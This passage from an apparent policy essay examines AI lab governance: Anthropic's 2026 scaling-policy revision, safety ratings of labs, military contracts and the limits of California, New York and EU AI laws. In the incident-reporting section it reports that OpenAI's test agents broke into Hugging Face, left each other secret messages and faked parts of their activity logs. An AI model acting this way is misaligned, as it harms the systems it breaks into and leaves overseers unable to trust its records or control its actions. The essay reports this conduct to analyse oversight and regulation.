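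On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the general pledge with narrower ones, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026).

| Situation | May 2025 policy | February 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic lacks the safeguards it thinks a model needs | Use equally strong interim measures or, if they fail, withdraw the model; pause training of comparable models until security is sufficient | No general promise to pause |
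| A rival goes ahead without such safeguards | Anthropic might lower its own requirements | Anthropic may proceed but must explain how rivals affected its reasoning |
| Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model | No separate rule | Delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead |
| All rivals with highly capable models have strong safeguards | No separate rule | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |

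The two remaining promises to delay cover the cases where replacement is least worrying. A lab with a clear lead has time before rivals catch up, and rivals with strong safeguards have a low k. Both promises apply only to highly capable models, which Anthropic defined in February as those that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one. Neither covers the more likely case in which several labs are close together and some have weak safeguards.

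Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it was responding to a situation it expected rather than one it had observed. According to Semafor, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

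Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons in its announcement: unclear evidence of danger, a political climate hostile to regulation, and safeguards that one company might be unable to build. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low. But a long laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high, and newer models appeared before such studies finished. As an example of a safeguard that might be out of reach, it cited security against the most capable state attackers, which a RAND report called "currently not possible".

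Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model was dangerous, because the admission could trigger a very expensive pause. A company that can proceed after admitting a danger may describe it more honestly but do less about it.

Mowshowitz accepts that changing the pledge openly was better than quietly breaking it later, but says Anthropic broke promises people had relied on. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. In an earlier exchange that Mowshowitz quotes, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic had dismissed a critic who thought the conditions for a pause were unclear. Hubinger now says he meant only that the policy stated where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them.

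The critics are right about what Anthropic led people to expect. It had called the policy unilateral, and few readers would have guessed that a footnote about rivals mattered more than the pledge. Whether the change was wise is a separate question, and Habryka himself thinks the old policy was unworkable. Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the revision but came to prefer it to a promise Anthropic would not keep. They still think it makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, though they note that it did not lower any existing safeguard.

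Anthropic's rules required the board to consult the Trust before approving the revision, so the board must have approved it. The trustees had no veto, and there is no public sign that they objected. Their appointees did not yet form a majority of the board. The episode suggests that the structure offers weak protection against competitive pressure, although nobody has shown that the directors gave up a particular safeguard to release a particular model.

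The trustees gained some say over Anthropic's use of the replacement argument. Anthropic must now publish regular Risk Reports on its models. Ordinarily the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy can approve a report, but the board and the Trust must both approve it if Anthropic's decision to go ahead depends heavily on the claim that rivals already impose similar risks. According to a later version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in April 2026 the company also let the trustees request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, and stated that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases that its promises don't cover. The board can change all of this after consulting the Trust, so these powers are weaker than the Trust's right to elect directors.

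### What restraint can still achieve

Some dangers come from a lab's own conduct, and no rival will reproduce them. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's own tests. If OpenAI had stopped those tests, its competitors would have had no reason to run them, so r would have been close to zero. The same is true when a lab protects its model weights from theft or monitors what its AI systems do inside the company. Guardians can insist on these precautions without worrying much about replacement, though the precautions may still slow their lab down.

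A careful lab can also make its rivals more careful by showing that a safeguard is practical. This lowers k in the formula. If k fell from 2 to 1.25 while h stayed at 1, the break-even point would rise from 0.5 to 0.8. Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own, and that some companies copied its filters against biological weapons. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies with such frameworks.

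It is harder to tell how many companies would have adopted these policies anyway. Anthropic credits ARC Evals, a nonprofit now called METR, with originating the idea, and governments were asking for similar policies. Anthropic's example can also lower standards, and Williams and Freund worry that other companies will cite its revision as an excuse to weaken their own promises without matching its new reports.

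A lab that slows down may also provide evidence for a law that would bind its rivals. Anthropic says its framework helped inform transparency rules in California, New York and Europe. It had also hoped that reaching a danger threshold would persuade governments to require stronger safeguards, but its test results were too ambiguous to make a strong case. An actual pause might have been more persuasive. Williams and Freund think it would have shown that Anthropic took the risks seriously, because companies rarely give up revenue to make a point. But if the evidence had remained unclear, a pause might still not have persuaded anyone.

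### Whether a careful lab must stay at the frontier

Anthropic thinks a careful lab that falls behind loses its ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit. In 2023 it called work with frontier models "an essential ingredient" in developing new ways to reduce risk. In the formula, lost influence is an extra cost of restraint. If a lab's continued presence at the frontier would prevent harm I later, holding back is worthwhile only if

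hx − rkx > I.

Suppose a lab forgoes 100 units of activity, each of which would cause 1 unit of harm. If rivals replace 30% of that activity and cause 2 units of harm with each unit, they add 60 units of harm, so the lab's restraint prevents 40 overall. The lab should therefore hold back unless it would lose influence worth more than preventing those 40 units.

The history of safety frameworks suggests that a lab needs to be near the frontier to have influence, but need not lead it. ARC Evals came up with the idea of these frameworks without building frontier models, though it probably needed a prominent lab to adopt the idea first. When Anthropic adopted it in September 2023, most people considered OpenAI's GPT-4 stronger than Claude 2. By February 2026 Anthropic's models were much closer to the front, yet the company reported that safety had made little headway with the federal government.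 Politics had also changed, so this doesn't show that the extra capability was useless, but it gives no sign that leading brought more influence over policy.

A short delay would probably reduce a lab's influence less than Anthropic fears. If Mowshowitz is right about Anthropic's third quarter, falling behind for a few months did not deter investors from its November listing. A lab that stayed behind for years could lose researchers, customers and the chance to study the newest systems. Outside researchers can study some of those systems, but only if other labs give them access.

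A lab at the frontier also adds to the pressure on everyone else. In the race model with fully hostile teams, no knowledge and μ at 1, a third team raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%. So Anthropic must do enough good with its influence to outweigh its effect on the race. Mowshowitz recalls that many people once believed Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. They may have misunderstood an ambiguous aim, but Anthropic now competes to build the most capable models.

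The argument for staying at the frontier is a plausible reason to reject a delay that would put a lab out of business, but a much weaker reason to reject a delay of three months. If a lab must always match its fastest rival to keep its influence, it can never use that influence in a way that would make it fall behind. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to use its rivals' behaviour as an excuse for going ahead in almost every case, and has promised to admit he was wrong if it makes a significant sacrifice to pause for an extended period.

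### Measuring replacement

Researchers could estimate r by studying what happens when a lab delays or restricts a model. They would need to know how much customers' use of rival models rose, which tasks moved, and whether those rivals refused more or fewer dangerous requests. To help separate replacement from ordinary growth, they could compare customers who had planned to use the delayed model with similar customers who had not. Rivals' internal schedules would show whether they launched earlier because of the delay or had already chosen the date.

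Anthropic's Risk Reports could provide part of the answer. When the company relies heavily on comparisons with rivals, it must explain what it knows about their safeguards and how that affected its decision. Outside reviewers could check whether it had assumed that rivals would immediately replace whatever it withheld. If the trustees refused to approve such a report and Anthropic held the model back, researchers could observe how a board acts under pressure and how quickly competitors fill the gap.

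## Whether labs with different legal forms behave differently

Anthropic's trustees are not known to have refused a Risk Report, so nobody has yet seen that test of a board under pressure. But labs with different legal forms have faced some of the same choices, and several organizations have graded them on safety. If legal form matters, the labs with mission guardians should have behaved differently from the others.

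### Few labs, and founders who chose their own rules

Only about half a dozen companies build models at or near the frontier, and only Anthropic and OpenAI have mission guardians. Even if a rating put those two ahead of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, a random ranking would produce the same result one time in ten, because there are ten ways to pick two labs from five. Researchers usually want a probability of one in twenty or less before they rule out luck, and no ranking of these five labs can meet that standard.

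A larger sample would not remove confounding, where a third factor produces both the supposed cause and the supposed effect. People who wear bicycle helmets may also ride more carefully, so comparing their injuries with other cyclists' can exaggerate how much helmets protect them. Similarly, Anthropic's founders designed the Trust because they worried about AI, and they would probably have run a fairly cautious lab without it.

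Much of the labs' conduct is also secret. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that few outsiders have assessed whether developers follow their own safety frameworks, partly because little information is public and no standard audit exists. A lab that publishes more can therefore look safer than an equally careful lab that publishes less.

Given these limits, the strongest evidence that structure affects behavior would be Anthropic and OpenAI both making a sacrifice that Google, Meta and xAI declined to make. A lab changing its conduct when its legal form changed under the same leader would also support that conclusion. The evidence would suggest that structure matters less if the two labs with guardians often disagreed, if ordinary companies did as well as they did, or if all the labs relaxed their promises together.

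### What the ratings reward

The broadest rating is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The index covers nine companies and uses evidence up to June 3, 2026. The institute collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, and seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each.

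The index is partly circular as evidence about legal form, because one indicator is whether a company's legal structure puts safety above profit. Companies can also earn credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing its call to prohibit superintelligence. The experts chose their own weights, so nobody can remove the effect of a single indicator exactly. But leaving out the whole governance area and averaging the other five letter grades gives Anthropic about 2.5 points, OpenAI 2.1, Google DeepMind 2.0, Meta 1.0 and xAI 0.5. The order is the same as in the full index, and OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind is tiny.

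*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the written policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most of its authors work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies risk management. The paper gave higher marks to firm, specific commitments than to phrases such as "may consider", and did not check whether companies kept their promises. The largest gap between the labs with guardians, Anthropic and OpenAI, and the rest was in risk governance, which covers decision-making, audits and board oversight. In that category, Anthropic scored 49% and OpenAI 35%, while xAI, Meta and Google DeepMind scored between 12% and 16%.

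Two other studies come closer to measuring what labs do. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned eight promises from 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence that each company had met them by the end of 2024. OpenAI met 25, Anthropic 24, Google 23 and Meta 20. The two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of their judgments, so a difference of one or two indicators means little.

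*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compares successive versions of safety frameworks, commitment by commitment. Claude models did much of the coding and all the reliability checks, and Zhu, an Oxford researcher, settled the disputed cases alone. The last column of the table, calculated from Zhu's counts, gives the share of changed commitments that a company weakened, removed or moved to another document. It excludes new commitments.

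| Lab | Who controls it | Future of Life Institute score, 2026 (maximum 4.3) | Stelling and colleagues, 2025 | Wang and colleagues, to end of 2024 | Changed commitments that became weaker, from Zhu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A trust elects most directors; founders hold most other votes | 2.66 | 34% | 80% | 88% |
| OpenAI | A nonprofit appoints the directors | 2.28 | 33% | 83% | 94% |
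| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, an ordinary listed company | 2.01 | 20% | 77% | 58% |
| Meta | Its founder, through extra votes | 1.32 | 21% | 67% | 46% |
| xAI | SpaceX, which Elon Musk controls | 0.65 | 16% | Not rated | 65% |

The labs with guardians take the top two places in the first three ratings. These ratings are not independent, since the Future of Life Institute drew on SaferAI's indicators and evidence. The lead is much larger for written policies than for the White House promises, where Google was close behind. Membership in the industry's Frontier Model Forum made more difference to scores on those promises than having guardians did, with members averaging 74% and the other companies 41%.

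The labs with guardians do worst in the last column, but their frameworks are not necessarily weaker than Meta's now. The Future of Life Institute's experts still graded Anthropic's framework highest after its February 2026 revision. Anthropic and OpenAI had made stricter promises, so they had more to loosen, while Meta's first framework was thin and its second added 57 commitments. Zhu also left out five Anthropic revisions for which the company had published a marked-up text. Still, if guardians protected a lab's promises from competition, Anthropic and OpenAI should have loosened fewer of theirs.

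The labs with guardians were not clearly more open about these changes either. By Zhu's stricter standard, 67% of the changes in Anthropic's largest revision could not be identified from the company's own account of it. The figure was the same for Meta's revision and 57% for OpenAI's, while xAI published no account.

Labs of every legal form have weakened their promises to pause development if a model becomes too dangerous. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all diluted or abandoned theirs. In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Axios interprets this as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have a durable replacement.

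### Safety reports at release

Labs usually publish a safety report, often called a system card or model card, when they release an important model. Anthropic did so for its main models in 2025. That April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one, saying it was not a frontier model. Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after people could use the model. As Stelling and colleagues point out, xAI released Grok 4 in July without a report, although its draft framework had promised to share test results.

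Legal form explains this pattern poorly, because OpenAI and Google have very different structures and both fell short. Who a company sells to may explain more of it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about their models, and the three that disclosed the most all sell mainly to other businesses. IBM, an ordinary listed company, scored 95 out of 100. Business customers have to answer for the software they buy, so they have reason to ask how a supplier tested it.

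But Anthropic also sells heavily to businesses, and it finished in the middle group with Google, OpenAI and Meta. Google ranked above OpenAI. Wan and colleagues suggest that the largest companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but gain little from a high one. This explanation fits most of the labs, but not xAI, which tied for last with 14 points.

Whistleblowing policies follow a similar pattern. The Future of Life Institute scored them from 0 to 10 and gave Anthropic 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0. Anthropic and OpenAI have published their policies, while Google disclosed many details of its policy only in the institute's survey. Having guardians may therefore make a lab more willing to publish its policy, but it has not made the policy noticeably better.

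### Support for safety bills

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024. Anthropic first asked for changes, and its chief executive later said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk supported the bill, although his company xAI had given up its status as a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of the PBC, a few months earlier. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two labs with guardians, therefore took different sides, while Musk, whose company had none, took the same side as Anthropic.

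The leaders' beliefs explain this better than their companies' charters do. Musk had warned about AI for a decade, and Anthropic's founders had built their company around similar fears. Rivalry may have contributed too, since Musk was in a legal fight with OpenAI, and xAI was still trying to catch up.

Labs' positions on a later Illinois bill, SB 315, match their legal forms much better. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it in 2026, while a trade association that includes Google and Meta opposed it. The association's opposition is weaker evidence than a statement from Google or Meta would be, because companies don't always agree with their trade associations. OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the company both when OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and when it endorsed SB 315, so nonprofit control alone cannot explain the change.

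OpenAI's leaders have also spent money opposing such laws. The Future of Life Institute reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, co-founded Leading the Future, a political group that has raised more than $125 million and campaigns against rules such as mandatory testing before release. OpenAI says it does not directly fund such groups. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards. Two companies with a similar stated mission can evidently hold very different views of what that mission requires in politics.

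### Military terms of use

In July 2025 the US Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI similar contracts, each worth up to $200 million. It later demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude for any lawful purpose. On February 26, 2026, Dario Amodei publicly refused to drop limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons.

Anthropic lost the contract. In March the department designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label it had never before applied to an American company, and ordered commanders to remove the company's products within 180 days. Anthropic sued the government twice over the designation.

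Two days after Amodei's refusal, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply its models for classified networks. After critics objected that the agreement left room for mass surveillance, OpenAI added language against intentional domestic surveillance. Google also reached a classified agreement. It said it still opposed domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without proper human oversight, but did not publicly ask the department for firm guarantees. xAI had already agreed to supply Grok and emphasized how it could help soldiers rather than which uses it would refuse.

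Anthropic's refusal is the clearest case in which a lab gave up money that its rivals were willing to take. The $200 million contract was small, about 1.2% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The designation was potentially much more expensive because it could also deter companies that work for the department.

The Trust probably did not cause the refusal. Its appointees became a majority of Anthropic's board only in April, about two months later, though directors who knew that was coming may have considered the trustees' views. Anthropic's PBC status made it easier to admit that the decision might cost shareholders money. But OpenAI's business was also a PBC, and it signed. Google had no such status when it gave up a Pentagon contract in 2018 under pressure from staff. Amodei's convictions explain the refusal better. Concern for reputation may have contributed, since a public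 stand against surveillance appeals to many customers and recruits, but OpenAI had the same incentive and still signed.

The restraint was also narrow. Anthropic had sought military customers since 2024, and press reports linked Claude, as part of a targeting system, to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed more than 100 people, mostly children. Amodei said he did not know how the military had used Claude, but that such a use would not have crossed Anthropic's limits because a person made the final decision. The Future of Life Institute's experts criticized Anthropic for "questionable military engagements" but gave it credit for its two limits.

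### Withholding a capable model

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general sale. The model had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, including some in virtually every major operating system and browser, and could write working attacks for less than $50 a run. Anthropic gave selected organizations access so they could fix their software first. On June 9 it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

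Keeping such a model off general sale for two months must have cost Anthropic some revenue, so this may be a real case of restraint, but it is harder to say what caused it. Anthropic's founders had talked for years about this kind of danger. A wave of attacks using Claude would have ruined the company's reputation with the businesses that buy most of its products, and large software companies among its customers wanted time to fix their flaws. Selling the model widely would also have taken a lot of scarce computing capacity. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws but weaker evidence that it was much better at finding them. Publicity about the model's power may also have helped Anthropic.

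The trustees had just gained their majority on the board, but nobody has shown that they or their directors asked for the restriction.

Other labs have held models back under different legal forms. OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 for most of 2019, the year it set up its for-profit subsidiary. Google had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, in 2021 but did not release it widely. In December 2022, soon after ChatGPT appeared, CNBC reported that Google's leaders had told staff the company had more to lose than a start-up if a chatbot gave wrong answers. Google launched a chatbot, Bard, within months. An ordinary company can therefore hold back a product for a long time to protect its reputation, but a rival's success can quickly lead it to launch.

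### xAI after it gave up its benefit status

xAI is a useful case because its legal form changed twice while Musk stayed in charge. It began as an ordinary company in Nevada in March 2023 and became a benefit corporation the next month, with the aim of making "a material positive impact on society and the environment". It quietly dropped that status in May 2024. As late as May 2025 it was still describing itself in court as a benefit corporation. If its own lawyers did not notice the change, the status had probably not affected many decisions.

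There are almost no comparable measures of xAI's safety work before May 2024. The company published its first draft framework in February 2025, so nobody can check whether it would have kept its promises better as a benefit corporation. Its later record is poor. Stelling and colleagues report that the draft set specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded on tests of hacking ability in July 2025. xAI removed those thresholds from the final version in August.

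SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, in a deal that valued xAI at about $250 billion. Between the Future of Life Institute's winter and summer ratings, xAI fell from a D to an F, and for the first time it did not answer the institute's survey. But the experts also complained that Grok had produced sexual images of real people, including children, and that scandal broke before the purchase.

By Zhu's count, xAI weakened 17 of the 27 existing commitments that it changed (63%) in its main revision before SpaceX bought it, from February to August 2025. In the revision published in June 2026, after the purchase, it weakened 24 of 34 (71%). The difference is small, and Musk's control explains this continuity better than either legal change does.

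### DeepMind's attempt to govern itself

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the terms prohibited military or surveillance uses of its technology. DeepMind's founders later spent years negotiating for more independence. They wanted a legal structure like those nonprofit groups use, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. In May 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google had ended the talks.

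DeepMind's public conduct didn't change right away. Google kept its 2018 ban on AI for weapons for nearly four more years. In 2023, under pressure from ChatGPT, it merged DeepMind with its other main AI group and assigned the combined lab to work on Gemini. In February 2025 Google dropped its ban on AI for weapons and surveillance, and by May 2026 it had agreed to supply Gemini for classified military work. About 600 employees, many of them from DeepMind, had written to Google's chief executive in April to oppose closer work with the Pentagon.

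An independent DeepMind might have refused. Its guardians could have held Google to the 2014 terms, which Google was free to abandon once it controlled both parties to the agreement. But Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, co-wrote the announcement that Google was changing its principles, and argued that democracies should lead in AI. If he believed this, a separate company under his leadership might have made the same choice, as OpenAI did. It would also still have needed a funder to pay for its chips.

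The failed bid left DeepMind with nobody outside its ordinary management who could stop a release. The Future of Life Institute says it is unclear which body inside Google could halt a release independently of executives. OpenAI's safety committee has that power, so the labs do differ legally, but this has produced no clear difference in their most expensive decisions.

### Separating structure from founders

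Labs with guardians have written more detailed safety policies, created more formal checks, and been somewhat more willing to support safety laws. Legal form may have contributed, but the founders' beliefs could account for nearly all of these differences. Comparing the labs gives no good reason to think that adding a trust to xAI, with Musk still in charge, would make it behave like Anthropic.

A change of leadership under an unchanged charter would be much more informative. Suppose Amodei left Anthropic and his successor wanted to accept the Defense Department's terms. If directors elected by the Trust insisted on the two limits, the structure would have preserved his policy after he left. If Anthropic dropped the limits within months, the policy probably depended on him. The result would be harder to interpret if most of the founders left together, because their controlling share would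 lapse and the structure would change too.

Rules that outsiders impose are also useful evidence, because the founders did not choose them. Researchers could compare the delays OpenAI's safety committee requested before and after September 2026, when Paul Christiano's appointment met California's condition for another separate director. If the delays became more frequent or longer after he joined, while the same executives ran the company, the executives' beliefs would be a less likely explanation for the change.

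Employees who have worked under different legal forms could also provide evidence. Jacob Coxon's criticism of OpenAI and Anthropic can't settle whether legal form affects behavior, because both labs have guardians. Someone who had asked for more testing at Google and later at Anthropic could say who heard the request at each company, how long an answer took, and whether anyone mentioned the board.

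## Whether outside law has bound the labs so far

A researcher who wanted more testing before a 2026 launch could appeal to state law as well as to the lab's board. Since January 1, 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has required the largest labs to publish a safety framework and follow it. New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year later, and the European Union has regulated general-purpose models since August 2025. These laws have a short record, but it is a first test of Toner and McCauley's view that only outside rules can reliably withstand profit incentives.

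The American entries below come from AGORA's copy of the California statute, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that rewrote the RAISE Act.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act (general-purpose models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on new models and critical safety incidents | Much the same, plus registration with the state | Document every model; for the most capable, also assess and reduce serious risks and report incidents |
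| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2025, with fines possible a year later |
| Enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general and Department of Financial Services | European Commission |
| Known penalties by December 2026 | None | None (not yet in force) | None |
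| Can officials stop a release? | No | No, though unregistered labs pay $1,000 a day | Yes, the Commission can require a company to restrict or withdraw a model |

### Promises that labs write for themselves

Most of SB 53's duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and only for models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so a lab that built a leading model with less computing would escape those duties for that model. The framework must explain how the lab handles catastrophic risk. The bill defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. It sets no particular standard for managing such risks, and developers only have to describe whether and how they do so, according to a California Assembly committee analysis.

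Under SB 53, a lab can also loosen its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. SB 53 did not prevent the company from dropping its general pledge to pause two months later.

The duty to follow the framework is still a real change, because a lab that ignored its own policy used to risk little more than bad publicity. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards its framework required for a model with such strong hacking abilities. OpenAI disputes this, calling the framework's wording ambiguous and saying the model's safety report clarified it (Nolan 2026). A lab can easily comply if it can decide at launch what its framework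 means. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has not publicly brought a case under the statute, so no court has considered how much freedom a lab has to interpret its own promises.

SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million is too small to delay a valuable launch. It equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. In the earlier example, launching early was worth $2 billion to a lab and officials had a 25% chance of proving the violation, so the fine would reduce the lab's expected gain by $250,000. Bonta could count several violations, and a judgment that a lab had broken its own safety rules might drive away customers, but the gap between $250,000 and $2 billion is enormous.

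SB 53 may help a lab's board more than it restrains the lab. Large developers must let employees who manage serious risks report dangers anonymously, and must share those reports and the company's responses with officers and directors every quarter. Such a channel would have been useful to OpenAI's directors in 2023. Late amendments narrowed the law's whistleblower protections, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on a product team who noticed a problem would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

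### A break-in that nobody had to report

SB 53 gives a lab 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the break-in to its own testing, KQED reports. The two companies then chose to tell the public. An official from the emergency office told legislators on August 10 that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local.

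*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why developers may not have to report an incident like the one in July. California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, in four categories. Three require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth has three conditions: a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, it does so outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, and the deception shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought the July incident might meet the first two conditions but doubted that it showed such an increase in risk, since nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited.

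The evidence of deception grew stronger after the official testified. In late August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported that the AI agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. About 700 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI had limited the investigators to 18 days of activity, and they had agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how the company responded. A state with power to investigate would not have had to accept those limits.

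The three states' shared definition spares labs from conflicting duties, but it also gives all three laws the same gap. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI asked California in August to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. OpenAI's proposed definition of an incident was narrow, covering conduct that could get past another company's security and compromise that company's confidential information. In November, *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), still listed better incident reporting among California's unfinished tasks.

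SB 53 requires labs to send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. OpenAI may therefore have told the state something about the models involved, but the summaries are confidential. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

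### The rules that legislatures gave up

Two stronger bills would have banned some releases. SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in August 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required them to be able to shut their models down and to hire outside auditors every year. An analysis for the California Assembly opened with a letter from current and former OpenAI employees, who wrote that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" were not enough to overcome companies' financial incentives to avoid oversight.

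Eight members of Congress from California urged Governor Gavin Newsom to reject SB 1047, calling its concerns hypothetical, and he vetoed it in September 2024. Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, believes it would have covered the July break-in. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the bill's audits would have begun in 2026, and an auditor might have asked how OpenAI kept its most dangerous tests contained.

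Wiener's next bill, SB 53, started out weaker, and amendments weakened it further. An earlier version would have required annual audits from 2030, according to another California Assembly analysis. According to the California Legislature, later amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, limited certain reportable incidents to those that cause harm, and removed the risk assessments of internally used models from public view. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the changes to lobbying by the technology industry.

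New York's law took a similar path. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 forbade labs to deploy a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after legislators agreed to amend it. She objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments of March 2026 replaced the ban with duties modelled on California's. They also cut the maximum fines by nine-tenths, leaving $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

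The amended RAISE Act bars a large lab from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. This rule resembles a licence, but the statement mostly covers ownership and contact details, and a lab that never filed one would owe $365,000 a year plus its unpaid share.

New York's regulator could become more important than these fines suggest, because it can write new rules on reporting, including what a lab must disclose after an incident. For now it is very small. It made its first full-time hire in September 2026, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that in November the regulator opened registration and the attorney general,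 Letitia James, announced her own enforcement unit. A proposed second RAISE Act would require audits by state-licensed firms and might limit labs' computing power, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

### Europe's stronger powers

The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, though it must still obey the Act.

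The code also relies on policies that companies write themselves. Each signatory chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk but promises not to go ahead with a model that fails them. It must also explain its reasoning to the Commission's AI Office in a report on each model. Officials can therefore question a weak criterion before anyone is hurt, but companies do not need their approval to release a model.

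A 3% fine on a company with $50 billion in annual sales would be $1.5 billion, which is large enough for a board to notice and 1,500 times SB 53's maximum for one violation. It is still too small to deter the lab in the earlier example, which would have to expect a fine of more than $8 billion. The power to withdraw a model from a market of about 450 million people is a stronger threat.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying parts of the AI Act, chiefly the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, while leaving the duties for general-purpose models in place. By December 2026 it had been able to fine developers of general-purpose models for only four months, and contested European cases usually take years. Nobody yet knows whether the Commission would order a popular model off the market if European businesses depended on it.

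### Money, expertise and Washington

Legislators also face the pressures that can weaken a board. OpenAI's reported spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman, wrote the RAISE Act. When he ran for Congress, Leading the Future, the $125 million political group that OpenAI's president co-founded, chose him as its first target.

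Some of the industry's money has gone to supporters of regulation. Anthropic has funded a group that supports safeguards, and Mission Local reports that employees of Anthropic and OpenAI gave Wiener's campaign for Congress hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of support. It is hard to show that any of this changed a particular vote. Hochul's complaint about vague drafting may have been sincere, and a legislator could reasonably have doubted in 2024 that the dangers were close.

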